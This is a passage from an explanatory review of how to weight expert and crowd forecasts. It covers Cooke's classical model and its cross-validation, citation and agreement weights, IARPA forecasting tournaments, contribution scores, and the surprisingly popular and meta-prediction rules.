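Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. Even 50 questions cannot reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one like A, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. The classical model can therefore remove very bad experts, but it has little basis for ranking the good ones.

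Many experts score very badly on statistical accuracy. In 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, 227 of the 320 experts scored below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. On ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss five true answers scores below 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, and found that about three quarters scored below 0.05. But 25 of the original 33 studies had at least one expert above 0.05, and usually two or more.

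Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels.

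This is good evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill while the weights are estimated too poorly to help, which is the leading explanation of the forecast combination puzzle. Only testing the weights on other questions can show whether they do better than equal weights.

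### Performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, first scored performance weights and equal weights on the same seed questions that had set the performance weights. Performance weights did better in all but one of the 33 studies, and the product of their two scores was typically 3.4 times as high. In the exception, a panel of four, all the weight went to one expert whose statistical accuracy was 0.03, while equal weights scored 0.37. Because analysts choose the cutoff to maximise this product, performance weights are almost certain to do better on the seed questions, so the result gives little evidence of how they would do on new ones.

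The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. He took 14 earlier studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies in 2008 and found that performance weights were still significantly better, though by less than on the original questions. When they extended it to 40 studies in 2009, they found no significant difference.

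Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one question shifts the weights towards whoever answered that question badly. Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave to the results, each expert gets half the weight. If one tail is removed, the first expert's probability for the remaining results is four times the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight and the pooled chance of heads rises to 68%. The pool then gives the removed tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Removing a head likewise gives that head a probability of 32%, so the pool looks very bad at predicting the removed tosses.

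The example is less damaging than it seems, because it depends on the heads and tails coming out exactly even. Since the tosses are independent, nine of them are a fair basis for predicting the tenth when all possible sequences are considered. But this defence holds for scores that add up question by question, which statistical accuracy does not, so Cooke may still be right about the tests by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng. The example does show how far a single question can move the weights. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 seed questions, removing one could put the leading expert's weight anywhere from 41% to 100%. This instability is a weakness of the weights as well as a problem for the test. Cooke and Colson also note that Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from the published ones for the same studies.

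Cooke's 2008 reply included a different test, on 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. Cooke set the weights on one half of a study's questions and scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 runs, but the runs aren't independent, because both runs in a study use the same experts. Counted by study, performance weights won both halves in nine, lost both in two and split the other two. Nine wins out of eleven is still good, but luck would produce a result at least that good about 3% of the time.

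Colson and Cooke's own test used every possible split of the seed questions into a set for calculating weights and a set for testing them. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the first set. The last column is the typical ratio of the performance-weighted pool's score to the equally weighted pool's.

| Share of seed questions used to set weights | Studies won by performance weights (of 33) | Typical score ratio |
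|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| All, with no separate test | 32 | 3.36 |

The authors prefer the 80% row, where 26 wins would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. They argue that weights from a few questions vary widely and do not resemble the weights a real study would use. This is reasonable, but a study with ten seed questions then has only two left for the test. In 2013 Cooke had recommended the opposite, with at least eight questions for the test and fewer than half for setting weights. For a ten-question study that is the 20% row, where 19 wins out of 33 could well be luck. The performance weights have the higher typical score in every row, so they probably have some advantage on this measure, but its size depends on the split.

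With the 80% split, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that performance weights outscored equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, with a typical score ratio of 1.63. The gain came entirely from informativeness. Statistical accuracy, which is a p-value, averaged 0.43 for the performance-weighted pools and 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. As a rough calculation, if every test had two questions and misses fell evenly on both sides, a pool would average 0.43 if its 90% ranges contained the truth about three quarters of the time, and 0.54 if they did so almost nine times out of ten. The performance weights gave ranges that were somewhat too narrow, while the wider ranges from equal weights were about right.

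Whether that is an improvement depends on how the score trades width against accuracy, and with a small test set the score rewards narrow ranges too much. On two questions, a perfectly calibrated pool has an average statistical accuracy of about 0.56, and a pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time averages 0.33. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles informativeness, so an overconfident pool with ranges half as wide scores higher, 0.66 to 0.56. With ten test questions, the averages in Cooke's simulations are 0.44 and 0.13, and the overconfident pool scores lower, 0.26 to 0.44. Colson and Cooke say that a small test set's weakness affects both kinds of weights equally, but it favours whichever pool has narrower ranges.

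Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared the typical error of three single-number predictions on 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' middle values gave an error 1.46 times that of the median of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the gain therefore comes from pooling whole distributions before taking the median, which requires no seed questions. On the Salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to the true value of 200. Performance weights reduced the typical error by about 12% compared with equal weights, but they were calculated using the answers to these same questions.

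The quality of a panel's best expert was the best predictor of how well performance weights did. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered much less. This fits the simulations, because the method works by finding a good expert, which it can't do if the panel has none. The organiser learns which kind of panel they have only after writing and scoring the seed questions.

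Hemming and colleagues tested the model outside Cooke's collection, on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Fifty-eight volunteers in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about events such as coral bleaching, and their answers were checked against later monitoring. Only 23 of the 58 had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05. The median score across groups was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with optimised performance weights, depending on the version. Again the gain came from narrower ranges, with no difference in median statistical accuracy. In some groups, the best guesses from optimised weights were less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual. All these scores come from the questions that set the weights, so if anything they overstate the method's performance. Hemming and colleagues concluded that an improvement cannot be guaranteed in advance, and that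 the main benefit of seed questions is letting an organiser check whichever weights they choose.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe took a harder line in an exchange with Cooke's side that began with *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They argued in the title of their 2015 rejoinder that only experimental evidence can determine whether unequal weights are useful. The existing database cannot fully answer their objection because it consists of commissioned studies, in which the true answers to the client's questions almost never became known.

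### Rankings, citations and agreement

Willy Aspinall and Roger Cooke's 2013 chapter *Quantifying scientific uncertainty from expert judgement elicitation* discusses a few studies in which experts ranked one another. Experts often know each other's work, and ranking them this way avoids the time needed to write seed questions, but the rankings were negatively correlated with measured performance. In Burgman's workshops, highly rated people were probably slightly more accurate. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Burgman scored best guesses, while Cooke scores ranges. A respected specialist may know more than anyone else in the room and still give ranges that are too narrow. The evidence comes from only a few panels, and it supports ignoring mutual rankings better than it supports reversing them.

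Citations are another measure of standing, and they can be counted without a questionnaire. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, tested citation-based weights on seven panels from a European and US study of nuclear accidents in the 1990s. Each expert's weight was proportional to the number of papers by other panel members that cited the expert's work. A paper counted once however many of the expert's works it cited, and self-citations did not count. The last column of the table gives the score of the citation-weighted pool (statistical accuracy times informativeness) divided by that of the equally weighted pool.

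| Panel | Accuracy, citation weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, performance weights | Citation score ÷ equal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Internal radiation doses | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Soil and plants | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 1.2 |
| Farm animals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
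| Deposition in rain | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.26 | 42 |
| Dry deposition | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.66 | 220 |

Only the performance weights were set using the answers, so the comparison between citation weights and equal weights is fair. The paper reports that citation weights won on four of the seven panels. They also scored slightly higher on the soil and plants panel, but every method failed on that panel. Even if that counts as a fifth win, five or more wins out of seven would happen by luck 23% of the time, and the two largest wins rest on only 37 citations.

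Weighting by citations worked poorly for the panel on early health effects, where three of the seven experts got 87% of the weight. No expert on this panel had a statistical accuracy above 0.0004, but the equally weighted pool reached 0.09 because their errors partly cancelled. Concentrating the weight on a few experts lost much of that benefit. On atmospheric dispersion, however, the most-cited expert was also the most accurate.

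Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang also asked whether citations could decide which experts to invite. They took four panels, removed the experts whom no other panel member had cited, and recalculated the performance weights. In the panel on early health effects, removing the one uncited expert reduced the statistical accuracy of the performance-weighted pool from 0.39 to 0.02. That expert ranked third of seven in statistical accuracy, but had the highest informativeness and the best product of the two. Cooke and his colleagues concluded that their data do not support using citations even to nominate experts.

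A last option is to trust the experts who agree with the rest. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined this in 40 panels with a total of 698 experts. Each panel had at least ten experts and ten seed questions. For each question, Cooke recorded whether each expert's 90% range contained the true answer. An expert's agreement was the number of matches between their record and the other panel members' records, minus the number of mismatches.

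The correlation between experts' statistical accuracy and their agreement with the rest of their panel was strongly positive in some panels and strongly negative in others, and averaged about −0.08. It tended to be higher in panels with higher average statistical accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.68. In inaccurate panels, the accurate experts tended to disagree with the others.

Cooke calls this hardly surprising, and some of it is built into the measure. An expert whose ranges always contain the truth will match the majority if most ranges contain it and stand out if most miss. Cooke reports a similar but weaker pattern for other kinds of agreement. An organiser would therefore need to know whether the panel as a whole is accurate before relying on agreement. Seed questions can show that, but they also measure every expert directly.

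## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments and weights from past scores

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probabilities of hundreds of events whose outcomes are known within months. Clients of Cooke's panels seldom learn the true answers, but a tournament organiser can compute weights from the early questions and test them on the later ones. Most of the evidence comes from two tournaments begun in the 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

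### ACE and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The first tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), started in 2011 and ran for four seasons of about nine months each. Five research groups recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA a combined probability for every open question each day. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA left out events that it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

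The project was also a large experiment in which thousands of volunteers made forecasts alone, in online teams of about 15, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some received an hour of training in probability. After each season, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and invited them to join elite teams.

IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups tried to combine human judgement with computer models. Forecasters joined the groups by random assignment, so no group could win by recruiting better people, and each had to find its good forecasters within a season. In one group, SAGE, 326 volunteers each made at least five forecasts on 188 questions in 2018, and 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 398 questions in 2019. SAGE's forecasters also took tests of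 reasoning and political knowledge, so its researchers could compare test results with track records.

### Correcting for difficulty and setting weights

Forecasters in these tournaments chose which questions to answer and when, so a raw average Brier score is a poor measure of skill. Someone who answers easy questions just before they close can beat a better forecaster who answers hard ones early. The Good Judgment Project's leaderboards therefore gave forecasters the median score of their peers for any question they skipped and any day before their first forecast. Under this rule, answering improved a forecaster's score only if they beat the median.

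A standardised score corrects for question difficulty. The organiser takes a forecaster's Brier score on a question, subtracts the average for the forecaster's group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.06 on an easy question where the average is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02, while another scores 0.20 on a hard question where the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The first has the better raw score but is one standard deviation worse than average, while the second is one standard deviation better than average.

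Item response theory, which examiners use for tests whose questions differ in difficulty, goes further. SAGE's researchers modelled the accuracy of each forecast as

accuracy = d(t) + λθ + error,

where d(t) is how easy the question is with time t left before it closes, λ is how sharply the question separates good forecasters from bad ones, and θ is the forecaster's skill. They also tried a simpler regression that adjusts for the question and the time left but treats all questions as equally revealing. They used the first 80 questions to predict the volunteers' accuracy on the other 108. Together with test results and activity levels, item response scores explained 57% of the differences between forecasters, against 41% for the simpler regression and 34% for standardised scores.

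The better measurements did little to improve the combined forecast. When SAGE's researchers weighted forecasters by their predicted rank, every weighting scheme beat equal weights in both seasons. Among the volunteers, the gain was between 0.09 and 0.16 standard deviations of the daily score, and the choice of method changed it by at most 0.07. Among the paid workers, the three ways of measuring past accuracy gave combined forecasts of about the same quality. Even the statistically significant differences deserve some caution, because the tests counted tens of thousands of daily scores that came from only 64 questions among the volunteers and 98 among the paid workers.

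Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used a much steeper weighting rule in the third year of ACE. Their 535 forecasters traded in a prediction market on 113 yes-or-no questions and stated a probability with every trade. The worst forecaster so far got a weight of 0.1, the best got 1, and the others fell in between according to their Brier scores. The rule then raised these weights to the fourth power, so a forecaster halfway up the scale had less than a tenth of the best forecaster's weight, and the worst had a ten-thousandth.

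| Combined forecast | Brier score (doubled scale) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Most recent 20%, with weights from past scores | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |

The last step replaces a pooled probability p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into 84%. This corrects for averages that are too close to 50% because each forecaster has only part of the group's information.

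The weights lowered the Brier score by 13%, about as much as discarding old forecasts did. The test was out-of-sample, because each forecaster's weight on a given day came from questions that had already closed, and the rule's settings came from earlier seasons. But according to the caption of the paper's chart, the weights also favoured people who updated often, so past accuracy may account for only part of the gain.

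### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, used their contribution score to weight forecasters. For each resolved question, the organiser computes the Brier score of the crowd's average without a given forecaster and subtracts the score with that forecaster included. The forecaster's contribution is the average of these differences, and it is positive if the crowd does worse without them. (Atanasov and Himmelstein print the subtraction in reverse, which would make helpful forecasters' contributions negative.) The contribution-weighted model gives weight only to people with positive contributions.

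In the earlier example, A, B and C put the chance of a debt default at 2%, 10% and 40%. If the government does not default, their average of 17.3% scores 0.030. Without A, the average would be 25% and score 0.063, so A contributes 0.033. B contributes 0.014 and C contributes −0.026. If the government does default, C contributes 0.200, and A and B contribute negative amounts. Contributions must therefore be averaged over many questions to distinguish a useful dissenter from a bad forecaster.

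Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate the appeal of the method with 20 equally skilled forecasters, of whom 19 always give the same answer and one gives a different one. Contribution scores identify the twentieth person as valuable, but the model can then give that person too much weight. Suppose that everyone's error variance is 1 and the twentieth person's errors are independent of the others'. Equal weights give an expected squared error of 0.905. Removing any one of the 19 improves the crowd slightly, so all 19 have negative contributions and the model gives the twentieth all the weight. The error then rises to 1.0, although splitting the weight evenly between the 19 and the twentieth would reduce it to 0.5. This happens because each contribution score measures the effect of removing one person while everyone else stays in the crowd, but the model drops all 19 at once.

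In ACE, with 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events, Budescu and Chen found that the contribution weighted model beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. They got similar results with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. Chen reports in a set of slides, *Contribution weighted model*, that the model works best when training or teamwork has created expertise in the crowd. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) used several years of tournament data to show that contribution scores could pick out forecasters who had an advantage from training or from working together.

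### How many questions it takes

Atanasov and Himmelstein took 515 forecasters who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project and randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21. Standardised Brier scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard adjustment for test length, uses this figure to estimate the correlation for shorter and longer records. The last column gives the chance that the person with the better record is really the better forecaster, assuming that skill and luck are normally distributed.

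| Resolved questions per person | Share of score differences due to skill | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 72% |
| 10 | 57% | 77% |
| 20 | 73% | 82% |
| 50 | 87% | 88% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% |

By this rough calculation, past scores on about eight questions are enough to pick the better of two forecasters 75% of the time, the level at which a judge can use full weights. Burgman's peer ratings would pick the better of two scientists less than 60% of the time.

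The calculation is optimistic because both halves come from the same period, when a forecaster had the same habits and amount of spare time. Leaderboard ranks in one season correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44 with ranks in the next, and ranks by prediction-market earnings correlated at 0.18 to 0.25. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, accuracy on the first half of the questions to close correlated with accuracy on the second half at 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among paid workers. With a correlation of 0.44, the better-ranked of two people in one season ranks higher in the next about 65% of the time. An organiser with nothing newer than last season's ranking should therefore move only about three tenths of the way from equal weights to the weights that ranking implies. The right fraction is probably a little higher, since next season's ranking is also partly luck.

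### Tests, effort and self-rated expertise

A new forecaster has no track record, so organisers have looked for other signs of skill. This table collects correlations from Atanasov and Himmelstein's review. A positive number means that people with more of the quality tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid competition, volunteers | Hybrid competition, paid workers |
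|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | – | – |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | – | – |
| Reasoning and numeracy tests | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Education | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | – | – |

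Past accuracy is the best predictor in all three groups, and what people do predicts accuracy better than what they say about themselves. Forecasters who update often and in small steps tend to be more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. Among measures that don't use outcomes, only the closeness of a person's forecasts to the crowd's predicted accuracy nearly as well as past accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.60.

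In Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big idea. In ACE, however, people's answers to a questionnaire about these thinking styles had no significant link with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that such questionnaires lose their value once people learn which answers look good.

SAGE's researchers tracked which measures best predicted forecasters' accuracy as questions closed. Before any results came in, test scores and personal details explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers and 11% of those between paid workers. After only 20 questions closed, past performance, which included activity as well as accuracy, predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. Among the volunteers, the best single predictor at first was the number of forecasts a person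 had made, and estimated skill overtook it only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and so differed less in effort, estimated skill was the best predictor from the start.

These counts cover questions in the whole tournament, not questions per person. The average volunteer answered 14 of the 188 questions, so most people had very short records when 20 had closed. This explains how effort could matter more than accuracy at that stage, even though about eight answers per person are already informative.

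Tests are still useful at the start of a tournament. In the volunteers' season, weights based on the tests and personal details alone beat equal weights, and adding past accuracy improved on them by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Past accuracy helped more among the paid workers. The researchers cut the tests from 106 items to 36 between the seasons without losing much predictive power. They recommend number puzzles and numeracy questions for organisers who need weights immediately.

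### Confidence over three years

Moore and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in the first three years of ACE. They measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. The average gap in Tetlock's study of political experts was 12 percentage points. Confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one.

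| Condition | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training cut overconfidence by at least half, and the effect lasted all season. Moore and colleagues can't explain why even untrained people working alone did so well. Regular scoring and feedback probably helped, although calibration was good from the start and did not improve with practice.

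The exception was forecasts of complete certainty, which made up 7.8% of the total and were right only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% were right 90% of the time. This overconfidence was worst soon after a question opened. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who says 100% and is right 84% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.160, against 0.134 for saying 84%. An organiser who uses a log-odds pool should cap forecasts at, say, 95% before pooling them, because a single certain forecast would otherwise decide the result.

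Forecasters also rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and these ratings had little connection with accuracy or calibration. On average, they underrated themselves. In the second year, when people placed themselves in one of five equal groups relative to others answering the same question, the average was 2.44, although it should have been 3. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, people rated themselves very consistently, with a correlation of 0.97 between self-ratings on one half of the questions and the other, but these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy.

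Confidence is therefore a poor source of weights in tournaments, although sharing it helped the pairs who looked at faint images. Those pairs' choices didn't include how sure they were, but a probability forecast does. In a linear pool, a forecast of 95% already pulls the average further from 50% than one of 60%. Any additional weight should depend on whether a person's confidence is usually justified, which can be judged only from past scores. People whose first forecasts were further from 50% did tend to be slightly more accurate, though, with a correlation of 0.15.

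### The winner and the top group

An organiser who relies on a tournament's winner may not be relying on one of its best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical error in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. Scores usually identify the better of two contestants. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But the overall winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

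The best forecasters in a large tournament may not get the best scores, because near-perfect forecasters give almost the same answers and get almost the same scores. Worse forecasters differ more, and when there are many of them, some will happen to err towards what occurred. Suppose that every event has a true probability of 50% and that lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and always totals 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random totals 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so about 15 out of 100 such people will do so.

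The result depends on some contestants being near-perfect forecasters. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, but winners still came from further down the ranking than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them would do well by luck. The simulation is best read as a warning against giving one person all the weight. The earlier estimates of how well past scores reveal skill are also less reliable for the top-ranked forecasters, because they assume that luck affects everyone's score equally.

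Choosing a group of top scorers is safer, since their errors from luck partly cancel. Whether the group beats the whole crowd depends on which errors people share. Suppose each forecaster's squared error has a part of 0.5 that everyone shares, because they all missed the same news, and an individual part of 1.0 that averages out. The average forecast of 1,000 people then has a squared error of 0.501. If the 20 best forecasters have an individual part of only 0.5, their average has an error of 0.525, slightly worse than the crowd's. Individual errors have almost entirely cancelled in a large crowd, so a small group can do better only if its shared error is smaller. If the shared part for the top 20 were 0.4, their error would be 0.425.

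In practice, small groups of good forecasters have often beaten the whole crowd, which suggests that they avoid some mistakes that the rest share. Budescu and Chen used contribution scores to find smaller crowds of top contributors. In simulations that Chen reports, choosing 15 contributors with 40 practice questions brought a saving of 46%. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied fantasy soccer, where people pick real players and earn points for their performance. The number of seasons a person had played and their past ranking explained 23% of the variation in the next season's points. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.48, close to the figure for ACE leaderboards. Small groups selected on past results beat the whole crowd. The study combined choices of players by counting votes, so the result may not carry over fully to averages of probabilities.

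The superforecasters are the best-known example. As Aldous notes, they kept their high accuracy for two years in a row, although with a season-to-season correlation of 0.44, the top 2% of one season should fall from about 2.4 standard deviations above the average to about 1.1 in the next. The elite teams they joined probably explain some of this persistence, since teamwork improved accuracy for ordinary forecasters too. Their record therefore overstates what an organiser would gain from selection alone.

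### Forecasters rating one another

No study of these tournaments appears to have asked forecasters to rate each other's expected accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review covers more than 40 measures of skill, none of which is a peer rating. The closest substitutes are measures of reputation. In Tetlock's study, experts who more often advised governments and businesses or gave interviews were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Among medical researchers, the correlation between accuracy and a measure of publications and citations was 0.00 in one study and 0.15 in another.

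The Good Judgment Project's teams would have been well suited to testing peer ratings. Each team had about 15 members who saw each other's forecasts and reasons for months, so they knew far more about each other than Burgman's scientists did after one-minute introductions. In the first two years, leaderboards showed members their teammates' scores, and members might have based their ratings on those. In the third year, the project replaced these leaderboards with a ranking of whole teams. A short questionnaire that season could have shown whether people who work together notice skill before they see it in the scores.

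## The state capitals quiz and people who predict others' answers

Weighting forecasters by past scores requires past outcomes, which an organiser may not have for a new kind of question. The organiser can instead ask each person for their own answer and a meta-prediction, which is a prediction of how others will answer. Several rules use these two replies to decide whose answers should count, and researchers have tested most of them on the same quiz about US state capitals.

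The quiz has 50 true-or-false statements, each of which names a state's largest city as its capital. Only 17 are true. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but someone who knows only that Philadelphia is large and historic will probably guess wrong. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) used answers from 89 people. The majority was right about all 17 true statements but wrong about 24 of the 33 false ones, which is more mistakes than the 17 someone would make by answering "false" every time.

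### Answers that are more popular than predicted

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer. The organiser asks everyone to answer a yes-or-no question and predict what percentage of other people will say "yes", averages the predictions, and picks whichever answer got a larger share of the votes than predicted.

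Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, illustrate the rule with the statement that Seattle is the capital of Washington. When asked whether this was true, 68% of people said yes, but on average they predicted that 89% would. "No" therefore got 32% of the votes when people expected 11%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Olympia. Many of the people who knew this also knew that the mistake is common, and expected fewer than 10% of the others to agree with them.

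Confidence cannot do the same job, even for people who reason perfectly. To prove this, Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions. Before voting, everyone knows how likely "yes" is to be right, and how many people will vote "yes" if it is right and if it is wrong. Each person then uses their own vote as evidence to update by Bayes' rule.

| | Philadelphia question | Columbia question |
|---|---|---|
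| Initial chance that "yes" is right | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is right | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is right | 67% | 17% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence are the same for both questions, and the linear pool is exactly 50% in each case, so an organiser can tell the questions apart only by people's predictions of how others will vote. Every prediction lies between the vote share expected if "yes" is right and the share expected if "no" is right. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the right answer always gets a larger share than people predict.

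This guarantee requires a very large crowd that shares an accurate picture of how people vote. Real crowds did less well, but the rule still helped. Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, reports that on the 210 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 21% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. (The 2017 paper gives 24% and 290 questions, but the studies that asked for confidence add up to 210.)

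Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split. If everyone predicts 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority answer.

On art prices, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias that came from sensible reasoning. Twenty art professionals judged whether each of 90 works was worth more than $30,000. Most works are not, so a professional who is unsure should guess low, but a majority vote counts this shared background knowledge twenty times. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, and the majority vote only 10%. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

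Three groups of students and other volunteers at MIT and Princeton took the capitals quiz. McCoy found that the majority was wrong about several of the same states in every group, whereas the surprisingly popular rule missed a few states that differed from group to group. More voters would therefore not have corrected the majority's repeated errors, but they might have improved the surprisingly popular rule's results.

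The rule fails when the people who know the answer assume that nearly everyone else knows it too. Suppose that 30% of a group know that the capital is Olympia and expect only 10% of people to say Seattle, while the other 70% say Seattle and expect 80% to agree. The rule picks Seattle because its 70% share of the vote exceeds the average prediction of 59%.

McCoy also discusses an objection about a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. Suppose that two people in a group of 100 belong to the sect and everyone expects about 1% of the group to predict the end of the world. The actual figure is 2%, which is more than expected, so the rule concludes that the world will end. McCoy attributes the error either to the sect having false information that others lack or to people misjudging how common such beliefs are, and neither problem is visible in the answers.

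### From meta-predictions to weights

The surprisingly popular rule gives a yes or a no. An organiser who wants a probability can use meta-predictions to set weights instead. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, weight each person by the gap between their own forecast p and their prediction m of the others' average forecast:

wᵢ = |pᵢ − mᵢ| / Σ |pⱼ − mⱼ|.

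Suppose the forecasters who put the chance of a debt default at 2%, 10% and 40% (A, B and C) expect the others to average 25%, 15% and 20%, respectively. The gaps between their own forecasts and these expectations are 23, 5 and 20 points, so their weights are 48%, 10% and 42%. B's weight falls from 33% under equal weighting to 10% because B's forecast is close to what B expects from the others. The pooled forecast is 18.7%, compared with 17.3% under equal weights.

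Martinie and colleagues call this rule meta-probability weighting. It is based on the idea that people start from common knowledge and then adjust for whatever they know privately, so a large gap suggests that someone's private information moved them a long way. But the gap doesn't show whether they moved in the right direction. The sect does even better under this rule than under the surprisingly popular rule. If its two members say 100%, the other 98 people say 0%, and everybody expects an average of 1%, the sect gets 67% of the weight.

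Martinie and colleagues tested the rule on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, with 459 people judging 100 each. They also pushed the pooled probabilities towards 0 or 1, which turns 70% into 89%. The rule's Brier score was 0.062 better than that of a plain average with the same push. The gain was about 0.09 on the hardest statements and not significant on the easiest, where nearly everybody knows the answer. The rule was still 0.058 better when they chose the best push for the average and kept their rule's setting unchanged.

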